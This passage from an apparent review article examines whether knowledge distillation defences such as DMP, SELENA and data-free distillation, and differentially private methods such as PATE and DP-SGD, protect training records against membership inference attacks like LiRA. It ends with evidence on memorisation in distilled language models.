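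The teacher was less sure how to classify the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images, so its answers had higher entropy. The average was 0.24 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.39 even on the lowest-entropy group of CIFAR-100 images. Within CIFAR-100, students trained on higher-entropy answers leaked more.

This is evidence that the DMP selection rule reduces the leak. Jagielski and colleagues also interpret the experiment as an attack on the full DMP defence, which removes high-entropy inputs and duplicates, because the attack still worked on the students trained with low-entropy answers. But they did not rerun DMP with its original networks and data, so the size of the remaining leak in those models is unknown.

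Across all of these tests, the student's accuracy did not indicate how much it leaked. When leakage rose, accuracy was unchanged at high temperatures, lower on CIFAR-100 images, and slightly lower when duplicates were present.

### The student's own training records

Distillation can protect only the teacher's training records, and the student can still memorise its own. This matters for DMP because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr allow the student's reference data to be confidential, as with unlabelled hospital records. They measured an attack accuracy of 51% to 54% on reference records and concluded that the risk was small.

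Jagielski and colleagues used LiRA to attack the student's training records on CIFAR-10. The attack was strongest when the attacker had the exact teacher, as might happen if the owner used a public model to label private data. It was weakest when the attacker had only similar data and trained substitute teachers, but the TPR still reached about 1% at an FPR of 0.1%, ten times the rate of guessing. They conclude that distillation should not count as protection for these records.

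In self-distillation, the teacher and student train on the same records, as they did in the original defensive distillation. Self-distillation often combines two losses:

ℓ = α · ℓ_soft + (1 − α) · ℓ_hard

ℓ_soft compares the student with the teacher's soft labels, and ℓ_hard compares it with the original labels. If soft labels protected the records, a larger α should make attacks less successful. Jagielski and colleagues found that it made them slightly more successful, probably because the student trains again on what the teacher had memorised.

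### Distilling with synthetic images

A model owner with no reference data can generate some. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained an image generator on the private CIFAR-10 records and used 25,000 of the generated images to distil the teacher. The white-box attack was right 51.3% of the time, the same as with real reference images, but the student's test accuracy fell from 65.0% to 56.8%.

Data-free distillation needs no reference data and no generator trained directly on the private images. In the version Aerni and colleagues tested, the owner first trains a teacher on the private data. The teacher's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, store averages of those signals from training. The owner then trains a generator to make images that reproduce these averages in the teacher, and trains the student on the images and the teacher's soft labels. Generator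 and student training alternate for 240 rounds, with 256 new images per round.

Some researchers had argued that distilling with synthetic images protects privacy because those images look nothing like the private ones. Aerni and colleagues found no earlier test of the method against membership inference, so they ran LiRA on it.

| Training | Test accuracy | Ordinary images: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Mislabelled canaries: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
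|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |

Data-free distillation leaked less about ordinary images than any other heuristic defence tested. On the mislabelled canaries, however, it leaked more than every other defence except RelaxLoss, which was slightly worse. The student's training data contained neither the canaries nor their wrong labels, so the information can only have come through the teacher.

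The data most likely leaks the same way it did with the parrot. A teacher that has memorised a horse labelled "ship" may give a slightly higher "ship" score to synthetic images that share some feature with that horse, even if a person would see only noise in them. As with RelaxLoss, a model that was never trained on the wrong label gives it almost no probability, so even a small trace in the student stands out. An ordinary horse leaves no such trace because the student learns to recognise it from the other horses. Aerni and colleagues tried to build a stronger attack on this defence and failed, but a better one may exist, so 72.2% is a lower limit on the leak.

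Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, also trace the risk in data-free distillation to a teacher that memorises individual records. They tested several other ways of training on synthetic data, including dataset distillation, which condenses a large private dataset into a small set of synthetic images and trains the final model only on those. Despite the similar name, dataset distillation doesn't train a student to imitate a teacher's answers.

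Its results on mislabelled CIFAR-10 canaries depended heavily on the starting images. When one method's synthetic images began as copies of private ones, LiRA's TPR was 18.0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and models reached 84.3% test accuracy. Starting from unrelated images cut the TPR to 0.18%, close to guessing, and the accuracy to 75.0%. Another method also began with private images, but LiRA's TPR against it was only 1.3%, at 84.5% accuracy. An undefended model reached 94.8% accuracy.

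A low attack rate can mislead here too. Some of the methods with very low attack success produced synthetic images that looked almost identical to the private ones. The LiRA attack used only the final model, but anyone who received the synthetic images could look at them directly. Zhao and Zhang do not count this as meaningful protection.

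## Does an ensemble of teachers close the leak?

A single teacher trains on every private record, so any of its answers may reveal information about them. An owner could train several teachers on different parts of the data and, for each record, use only the answers of teachers that were not trained on it. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence called SELENA (short for "self ensemble architecture") on this idea. Unlike DMP, SELENA needs no outside reference data, because it distils on the private records themselves.

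### How SELENA works

The owner chooses a number of teachers, K, and the number of teachers, L, that will not train on any given record.

1. For each private record, pick L of the K teachers at random and withhold the record from them.
2. Train each teacher on all the records not withheld from it.
3. Average the answers of the L teachers that never saw a record to get its soft label.
4. Train a student on the private records with these soft labels, delete the teachers and the soft labels, and deploy the student.

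Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with five teachers, two of which skip each record.

| Record | Teachers that train on it | Teachers that label it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Suppose B is a photograph of a horse that someone has labelled "ship". Teachers 1, 4 and 5 may memorise the mistake and give "ship" a high probability. But B's soft label comes from teachers 2 and 3, which have learned about horses from other pictures and might give "ship" a probability of 0.01. The student trains on B's picture without receiving its wrong label.

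In the main experiments K was 25 and L was 10, so each teacher trained on about 60% of the records. The teachers' training sets overlap, which gives each teacher enough data to stay accurate. PATE, an earlier multi-teacher method, gives each teacher a separate part of the data, which would be only 4% with 25 teachers. Raising L with K fixed makes attacks on the student less successful, but it leaves each teacher with less data and eventually makes the student less accurate.

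### What the proof covers

The ensemble of teachers could also answer queries directly, without a student, in a version Tang and colleagues call Split-AI. If a query exactly matches a training record, the teachers that were not trained on that record answer it. Otherwise, Split-AI picks a training record at random and uses the teachers that were not trained on that one, so the same number of teachers answer in both cases.

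A single answer from Split-AI provably reveals nothing about whether the queried record is a member. The proof uses a game in which the attacker supplies 2n records and the owner trains on a random half of them. The attacker then gets Split-AI's answer on one record and guesses whether it was in that half.

If record A is a member, Split-AI answers with L teachers trained on random selections from the other n − 1 members. If A is not a member, Split-AI picks a random member B and uses the L teachers not trained on B. Those teachers were also trained on random selections from n − 1 members, none of which is A. The answers have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no attacker can be right more than 50% of the time, even by choosing the most exposed record in the dataset.

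The proof assumes that the attacker queries only the record itself, and Split-AI fails when that assumption doesn't hold. If an attacker changes one pixel of a training image by one step, Split-AI finds no match and may use teachers that trained on the original. On CIFAR-100, this raised the attack's accuracy from 50.8% to 66.0%. Repeating the same query also works, because the answer for a member never changes, while the answer for a non-member varies with the random choice of teachers.

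Distillation removes both weaknesses. The owner queries the ensemble once on each unaltered training record, and outsiders can query only the student, which always gives the same answer to the same input. On CIFAR-100, altering a pixel did not help an attacker against the student.

The guarantee for the student is weaker, however. Suppose the distribution of the student's answers differs from the ensemble's by at most α for all but a share β of the records. An attacker with one query is then right at most 50% + α + β of the time. The proof does not guarantee that α and β are small, and the bound applies to a randomly chosen record instead of the most exposed one.

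On Purchase100, the Split-AI ensemble classified 82.6% of the training records and 83.0% of the test records correctly, while the student classified 82.7% and 79.3%. The student had apparently learned the ensemble's answers on the private records better than on new ones, which leaves a small sign of whether a record was in the training set.

### Accuracy and attacks in the original tests

Tang and colleagues tested the student against simple threshold attacks, trained attack models and label-only attacks. They also designed adaptive attacks for an attacker who knows half of the training set. This attacker trains a shadow Split-AI on the known members, estimates the soft label that the real ensemble would have given a record, and compares it with the student's output. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack in each case. The last column is for an undefended network whose training stopped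 when it reached about SELENA's test accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence: test accuracy | No defence: best attack | Adversarial regularisation: test accuracy | Adversarial regularisation: best attack | SELENA: test accuracy | SELENA: best attack | Early stopping: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 83.2% | 67.3% | 78.5% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| Texas100 | 52.3% | 66.0% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 55.1% | 66.0% |
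| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 74.8% | 71.5% | 59.0% | 74.6% | 58.3% | 63.6% |

SELENA lowered test accuracy by at most 3.9 points, and it beat early stopping, which adversarial regularisation had failed to do. The gap between training and test accuracy also shrank, from 23 points to 3.5 on CIFAR-100, so the protection does not come from confidence masking. The adaptive attacks had the largest effect on CIFAR-100, raising the best attack's accuracy from 55.1% to 58.3%. The main drawback is the extra computation. On one graphics processor, training on CIFAR-100 took 29.6 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for an undefended network, although an owner with enough processors can train the teachers in parallel.

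These are average accuracies, and the evaluation did not include LiRA. Aerni and colleagues later rebuilt SELENA on CIFAR-10 with the same K and L and ran LiRA against the students. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 6.8% of ordinary members, about half its rate against an undefended network. The students' test accuracy was 93.0%.

### How a wrong label gets through

The proof covers one record at a time, but the student learns from the ensemble's answers on all of them. Suppose record C in the example is almost the same photograph as B, but correctly labelled "horse". Teachers 1 and 2 label C. Teacher 1 trained on B but not C, and may have memorised B's label, "ship".

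If teacher 1 gives C a 0.93 probability of being a ship and teacher 2 gives it 0.01, C's soft label has 0.47 for "ship". B's soft label still has 0.01. Because B and C are nearly identical, the student cannot fit both labels and might output about 0.24. If B had not been in the training set, teacher 1 would have classified C as a horse, and the student would have given "ship" about 0.01. On LiRA's scale, the two outcomes are −1.2 and −4.6, which are easy to tell apart.

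With 25 teachers the effect is at least as strong. Each record trains 15 of them, so on average six of the ten teachers that label C have trained on B. SELENA excludes these six from labelling B, but their labels for C can still reveal information about it. Plain distillation leaks in a similar way, as when the teacher's labels for pictures of red cars revealed that it had trained on the parrot, but in SELENA the picture whose label leaks the information is also a private training record.

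Aerni and colleagues tested this with several sets of canaries, training 64 students for each set.

| Records attacked | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 6.8% |
| Mislabelled images | 13.8% |
| Mislabelled images, each with a correctly labelled copy that is present half the time | 52.7% |
| Mislabelled images, each with an equally mislabelled copy that is always present | 99.7% |

When mislabelled images had no copies, SELENA exposed fewer than half as many of them as HAMP did, and far fewer than RelaxLoss or data-free distillation. Withholding a record from the teachers that label it therefore gives it real protection when no similar record is present.

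The figure of 52.7% is close to the most the attack could achieve. Aerni and colleagues took 250 images, gave each a correctly labelled copy and a mislabelled copy, and included each copy independently in a student's training data with a probability of one half. They attacked only the mislabelled copies. When a mislabelled copy was a member, its correctly labelled twin was also a member only half the time. Without the twin, most of the wrong label's influence could not reach the student. An attack that succeeded whenever the twin was present and never otherwise would have a TPR of 50%.

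The ceiling is approximate, because some mislabelled images leak through similar images. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled images without copies. If it found the same share of canaries whose twin was absent, it must have found about 92% of those whose twin was present.

The last experiment removed this limit. Aerni and colleagues put one mislabelled copy of each canary in every training set and varied only whether the canary itself was included. If the canary is absent, the teachers that label the copy were not trained on the picture, so they usually give it the correct class. If the canary is present, about six of the ten teachers that label the copy have learned the wrong label and pass it on to the student. The student therefore learns the wrong label only when the canary is a member. LiRA identified 99.7% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 99% with no false positives.

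### Do such pairs occur in practice?

Tang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their appendix. They described a dataset with two nearly identical records that have different labels, and said they could not offer a proof for SELENA in that case. They expected such pairs to be too rare to matter in real data.

To test this, Tang and colleagues took each CIFAR-100 training image, found the closest test image with a different label, and measured how much the training image's membership could affect the ensemble's answer on that neighbour. The attack did little better than guessing when the pixel distance was above 6, and improved at shorter distances. Only 6 of the 50,000 training images had a neighbour within a distance of 1. They also argued that their trained attack models had all the information needed to exploit similar records, but acknowledged they could not prove the models had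 learned to do so.

Pixel distance can miss pairs that a network treats as alike, because a small shift in a photograph changes many pixels. Aerni and colleagues instead searched CIFAR-10 by comparing features from a large image model. They found a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane", and a hairless cat that resembles a small dog. Only some of the pairs contained a labelling mistake. The researchers argue that one such pair is enough, because privacy should be judged by the most exposed person.

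The 52.7% figure comes from exact copies, so it probably overstates the leak for most natural pairs, which are less alike. But the 13.8% figure did not depend on planted copies. When Aerni and colleagues queried Split-AI directly on mislabelled images, LiRA did no better than guessing, as the proof predicts. When they queried it on each image's nearest neighbour in the rest of CIFAR-10, the attack worked about as well as it did against the student, so the wrong labels had leaked through similar images already in the dataset.

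The 99.7% result is harder to relate to ordinary data. Aerni and colleagues found no pair of similar CIFAR-10 images that were both mislabelled, and they call the setting "not entirely realistic". The setting does resemble data poisoning, which an owner who collects data from the public would have to consider. Removing near-duplicates, which also helped with plain distillation, should guard against both accidental and deliberate pairs.

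### Other defences that need no public data

*Resisting membership inference attacks through knowledge distillation* (Zheng, Cao and Wang, 2021) proposes complementary knowledge distillation and a variant that trains nearly 40% faster. Hu and colleagues explain in their survey that both methods take all their distillation data from the private training set. Zheng and colleagues report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than DMP, adversarial regularisation, dropout and DP-SGD.

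Chourasia, Enkhtaivan and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy*, also avoid public data. They report results comparable to DMP's on Purchase100 and Texas100, and a much better balance of privacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier defences that use no public data.

Aerni and colleagues did not re-test either defence, so the evidence for both is closer to SELENA's original evaluation than to the later one. Using private records for distillation also makes the same leak possible. If a teacher trained on one private record labels a similar one, it can repeat a mistake it memorised from the first, even if no teacher ever labels a record from its own training set.

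## Do defences with a mathematical guarantee do better?

The evidence for each defence so far is that particular attacks failed against it, but stronger attacks often succeeded later. Differential privacy instead limits how much a training procedure can reveal about any single record. This limit holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

### What differential privacy guarantees

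Two training runs on the same data usually give different models, because the starting parameters, the order of the records and any added noise are random. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of the possible results. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

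Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for failure. δ should be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record would satisfy the definition with δ at that level.

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attack answers "member" about a certain record. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the two probabilities are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates:

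TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the attack's "non-member" answers gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

Suppose δ is 0.00001 and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 1, e^ε is 2.72, and the attack can identify the record at most 0.27% of the time. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than 3% of the records the attacker flags are members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. The first limit is then 298%, which rules out nothing, and the second is 99.97%. With the same proportion of members among the candidates, 91% of the flagged records could be members.

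As Aerni and colleagues point out, these rates are for one fixed record, so the limit applies to the most exposed person in the data as well as the average one.

The formulas that convert ε into a limit on an attacker's accuracy allow for the worst procedure with that ε, so a particular procedure may be safer. In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) directly analysed the kind of noise used in DP-SGD, the most common private training method. In one setting with ε = 4, they proved that if a record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, an attacker can guess correctly at most 68% of the time, even knowing every other record. The older formula gave a limit of about 98%.

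The guarantee covers one record rather than one person, so for someone who contributes five photographs, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 5. Near-duplicates weaken the protection in the same gradual way, whereas a single mislabelled copy was enough to defeat SELENA.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small group of records, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. DP-SGD changes how training computes each update.

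1. Form a random group by including each record with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the group.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected size of the group.
5. Move the parameters against this noisy average, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

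Clipping matters because an odd record can have a very large gradient. Suppose a group contains 63 ordinary images with gradients of length 0.5 and one mislabelled image with a gradient of length 20. The mislabelled image accounts for 39% of the total length. Clipping at C = 1 reduces its share to 3%. After clipping, no record can move the sum by more than C, whatever it contains, so the trainer knows how much noise is needed to hide any one record's contribution.

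The running total, known as privacy accounting, largely determines whether the final ε is useful. For a fixed δ, ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps. In an example from Abadi and colleagues with 10,000 steps, q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best general method available at the time gave ε = 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this lowers the limit on an attack's TPR from almost 100% to about 0.35%, although the model is the same.

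The resulting guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters and controls all the other training records.

### PATE: distillation with a guarantee

SELENA imitates Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), but without the mathematical guarantee. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, describe PATE as follows.

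1. Split the private records into separate parts and train one teacher on each part, with any learning method.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public input and count their votes for each class.
3. Add random noise to every count and release only the class with the highest noisy total.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public inputs, train a student on the results, and deploy only the student.

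Each private record is in only one teacher's training data, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 200 teachers vote on a digit and the noise on each count averages 20 votes in size. If 180 choose "7" and 20 choose "1", the noise reverses the result less than 0.1% of the time, and one changed vote makes almost no difference. If the vote is 101 to 99, the noise often decides the winner, so an attacker also learns little from the result.

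Releasing only the winning class also removes most of the detail through which plain distillation leaks, because the student never sees any teacher's probabilities.

The student answers all later queries without using the teachers, so the privacy loss stops growing once it has its labels. On MNIST, 100 labels gave ε = 5.80 under a general calculation. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 2.04 with an analysis that assigns a smaller loss to labels on which the teachers agree strongly. The student's accuracy was 98.00%, compared with 97% for the DP-SGD network of Abadi and colleagues at ε = 8. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the student needed 1,000 labels and reached 90.66% accuracy at ε = 8.19.

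### What the guarantees cost

Private training lowers accuracy much more on harder data. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite a comparison of private training on CIFAR-10 in which the best network at ε of about 1 reached only 60% accuracy. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8, which by the formulas above gives almost no protection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best networks trained without privacy exceed 99%.

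PATE also needs public data resembling the private data, and enough private records to divide among the teachers. With 50,000 records and 250 teachers, each teacher gets only 200. DP-SGD needs no public data, although pretraining on public data before using DP-SGD on the private records improves its accuracy.

PATE requires the computation to train every teacher. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record, and its more accurate versions average the gradients of several altered copies of a record before clipping. Even so, Aerni and colleagues found that their DP-SGD networks took about as much computation to train as the least demanding heuristic defences they tested.

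The usual argument for heuristic defences is that DP-SGD reduces accuracy. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, which proposed a heuristic defence in 2025, still makes this argument. Aerni and colleagues object that such comparisons hold the two sides to different standards. They re-tested five heuristic methods, all of which gave up any guarantee to gain accuracy. The original evaluations compared these methods with DP-SGD networks that kept a moderate guarantee, and none included a DP-SGD network with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

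### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

Aerni and colleagues therefore treated DP-SGD as one more heuristic. They cut the noise until the networks were accurate, regardless of the resulting ε. They also used later improvements to the method, including eight altered copies of each image and a running average of the parameters.

The five competing methods were HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA, data-free distillation and self-supervised learning. Self-supervised learning was not designed for privacy. It first trains a network on unlabelled images to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly, then trains a simple classifier on the labels. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. Their attack checked how similar the network's representations of altered copies of an image were, because training on an image makes them more alike. Since the first stage ignores labels, they used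 images from ImageNet as canaries instead of mislabelled images.

Against DP-SGD they tried mislabelled images, ImageNet images and random uniform images as canaries, and reported whichever leaked most.

| Training | Test accuracy | Ordinary images: LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Canaries: adapted attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 93.0% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
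| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

At 88% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed about a tenth as many canaries as HAMP, the best heuristic defence. At 91%, it leaked at least 5.5 times less than heuristic defences of similar accuracy. In both settings, ε is too large for the guarantee to rule out any attack.

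SELENA and data-free distillation were one to two points more accurate than the 91% DP-SGD network, but leaked far more. When Aerni and colleagues tried to match their accuracy by halving the noise again and training for longer, DP-SGD gained less than a point and its leakage jumped to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate and leaked less than this second DP-SGD network, though an attacker still identified more than half of its canaries. On this dataset, DP-SGD's advantage therefore holds up to about 91% accuracy and disappears slightly above that.

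The experiments covered only CIFAR-10 because they required a lot of computation. The choice of canaries also affects the ranking. SELENA was tested with canaries chosen to exploit its weakness, and a better attack on DP-SGD may appear.

### Why a vacuous guarantee can still protect

A large ε means only that the proof cannot rule out a leak. The standard calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step. In the network with ε of about 3,558, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 and a clipped gradient could have a length of 1. A record could therefore shift a single update by five standard deviations, which is easy to detect for an attacker who knows the other gradients. The proof adds up these opportunities over all of training. Aerni and colleagues' attacker saw only the final model, after thousands of updates from other records had mixed with the traces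 of this one.

Clipping still limits the influence of each unusual record when there is little noise. A mislabelled image of a horse, for example, cannot outweigh thousands of correctly labelled ones through one very large gradient. The 91% network also trained for only 16 passes over the data, compared with 200 for the undefended network, so it had less time to memorise. The comparison does not separate the effects of clipping, noise and short training.

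Measured leakage is sometimes close to the proven ε. Modi and colleagues describe earlier audits that used specially designed canaries and found leakage within 30% of the proven value, sometimes with access only to the final model. For their own audits, they trained 200 networks with a canary and 200 without, then calculated the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. For CIFAR-10 networks with a proven ε of 10, this estimate was 0.47 with a mislabelled image as the canary and 2.93 with a canary built to point in an unusual direction. On MNIST, the same two types gave 2.45 and 3.46. The proven ε was several times larger than these estimates, but the ratio varied widely.

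In other tests from 2026, DP-SGD also worked better against known attacks than its ε suggests. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) ran four attacks, including LiRA, and all of them performed close to chance when ε was about 6 to 9. *DIME* (2026) extends the result from classifiers to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. Five attacks fell to near chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10. That test kept all the photographs of any one person either in the training set or out of it, because the guarantee does not cover a whole person. Its success rates are averages over the photographs, so they don't measure the risk to the most exposed one.

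*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) found that attackers who could also query models saved early in training did better against both undefended and DP-SGD networks. The gains against DP-SGD were modest on some measures but clearer in the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, especially on CIFAR-100. An owner who relies on DP-SGD with a large ε should therefore avoid publishing intermediate models, but with a small ε the guarantee covers them too.

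### Why the best accuracy may require memorisation

DP-SGD's sudden failure near 92% accuracy may reflect a limit that applies to any defence. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model sometimes has to memorise individual labels to be as accurate as possible. For a record with input x and label y, memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

mem = Pr[a model trained with the record predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained without it predicts y for x]

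This is also a measure of exposure, because the two probabilities are the TPR and FPR of the correctness rule for that record.

Feldman starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. A hairless cat may appear once among thousands of ordinary cats. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training images are the only examples of their kind, and each kind makes up about one in 50,000 future images. Together these kinds account for 2% of future images, and a model that ignores the lone examples will get most of that 2% wrong.

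*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that a mislabelled image and the sole example of a rare group look statistically the same during training. The model therefore has no reliable way to memorise only the useful rare images and ignore the mistakes. Fitting a wrong label usually lowers accuracy only slightly, because few future images resemble the mislabelled one, while ignoring a rare group lowers accuracy on all its members. The most accurate strategy is to fit both.

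By definition, differential privacy with a small ε limits how much any one training example can change a model's predictions. If a model trained without a particular photo of a hairless cat labels it correctly 5% of the time, then at ε = 1 a model trained with it can do so at most about 14% of the time. Better engineering cannot remove that part of the loss of accuracy. Defences without a guarantee face the same conflict between accuracy and privacy. If a model labels the photo correctly only after training on it, an attacker can use that difference to infer that the photo was in the training data.

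Modi and colleagues propose a filter that shows the same trade-off in another form. During DP-SGD training, it repeatedly removes the few records in each class with the largest gradients. They prove that this leaves the guarantee unchanged. The filter cut the measured ε from 0.47 to 0 for the mislabelled CIFAR-10 image, and from 2.45 to 0.69 for the mislabelled MNIST image. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points in all but one of 25 settings.

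Modi and colleagues also repeated part of Aerni and colleagues' comparison and got the same 28.5% for HAMP. Their filter, without any noise, cut the figure for the same label-only attack to 0.95%. But the filter protects unusual records largely by keeping them out of training, and it removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They report only mild harm to minority groups when the groups are large enough or the filter removes few records. They also warn that low measured leakage does not guarantee protection against future attacks.

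Later work supports parts of Feldman's account. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) found that a record's exposure correlates strongly with how hard it is to learn, and that the most exposed records become vulnerable early in training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases also helps a model handle new combinations of them, in which case avoiding memorisation would harm generalisation even more.

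How much accuracy could be lost depends on the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports experiments on images and text that support the theory, but notes that the theory's formal assumptions may not fully hold for more typical datasets. Aerni and colleagues leave open whether very high accuracy and strong privacy are incompatible on CIFAR-10. The conflict between accuracy and privacy is weaker when public data already contains the rare cases, since a model trained on many public images of hairless cats does not need to memorise the one in the private set.

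## Do distilled language models leak their training records?

Most of the evidence on distillation so far comes from classifiers, which produce one list of probabilities per input. A language model produces a list for every token (a word or part of a word), covering a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A 256-token text therefore gives the student 256 soft labels. The teacher can also generate text, so engineers have three main ways to train a student.

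- In soft distillation, the student reads existing text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.
- In hard distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, so it also works for someone copying a model through its answers.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token of that text, and the student moves its own probabilities towards them.

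Researchers have looked for leaks using membership inference and memorisation tests. In a memorisation test, they give the model the start of a training text and check whether it continues the text word for word.

### Does memorised text pass from teacher to student?

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web texts and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model of the student's size directly on the texts. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

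| Share of training texts memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Fine-tuned model of the student's size | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Distilled student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The student memorised less than half as much as the fine-tuned model in every family, and it predicted new text better. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the training target. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 1, even where a small model cannot predict it from general knowledge. A student that cannot match the teacher's confidence can learn a flatter distribution instead, and then it does not reproduce the text.

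In the Pythia experiment, the teacher and the fine-tuned model had both memorised 676 of the 706 texts that the student memorised. These texts were mostly easy to predict and compress. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised but the fine-tuned model had not, so its memorised texts were not a random sample of the teacher's.

Hard distillation gave the same overall rate of 0.07%, but the student reproduced 50 texts that only its teacher had memorised. The teacher continued each text from its first 50 tokens, so it could write out the original if it had memorised it, and the student would then train on a copy.

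A higher temperature reduced memorisation, although it had made membership inference against distilled classifiers more successful. Both results can be true because flatter soft labels make exact reproduction less likely but still carry information about the teacher's training data.

Borkar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which texts a student would memorise, using the teacher's predictions and how well each text compressed. It found every memorised text in their tests, and 99.4% of its flags were correct when a quarter of the candidates were memorised. At the real rate of 706 memorised texts in a million, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms, but removing those texts would discard only 0.2% of the data. When they removed the 706 texts before distilling, the student memorised four new ones, although the teacher had still trained on all the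 texts.

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found more memorisation after hard distillation. Teachers trained on between 12 million and 48 million sentence pairs, then translated the source sentences themselves. Students trained on these new translations, while models of the same size trained on the original ones. The students reproduced the original translations 3.4% more often than those models did, though on average the teachers' output contained only 18.4% of the originals.

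The difference was larger for extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the full training translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source. As a share of the translations each model reproduced, extractive memorisation was 57% more common in students. One student translated a Polish phrase as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" even when the words for "in football" were missing.

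Yet Dankers and Raunak found that the examples most dependent on memorisation in the teacher, by Feldman's measure, did not stand out in the students. Students also reproduced very little where the teacher had low confidence. The two studies disagree about the total amount of memorisation, but both suggest that most of the unusual examples a teacher memorises do not pass to the student.

The training loss also affects how much a student leaks. Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 instructions with answers and counted how often they reproduced the answers exactly. The largest student reproduced 52% after ordinary fine-tuning, 47% after soft distillation, 32% after hard distillation and 9% with a reversed loss. The usual loss penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher considers likely. The reversed loss mainly penalises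 it for giving high probability to tokens the teacher considers unlikely, so the student need not copy everything the teacher might write. These rates come from one small dataset, which the models had evidently memorised heavily.

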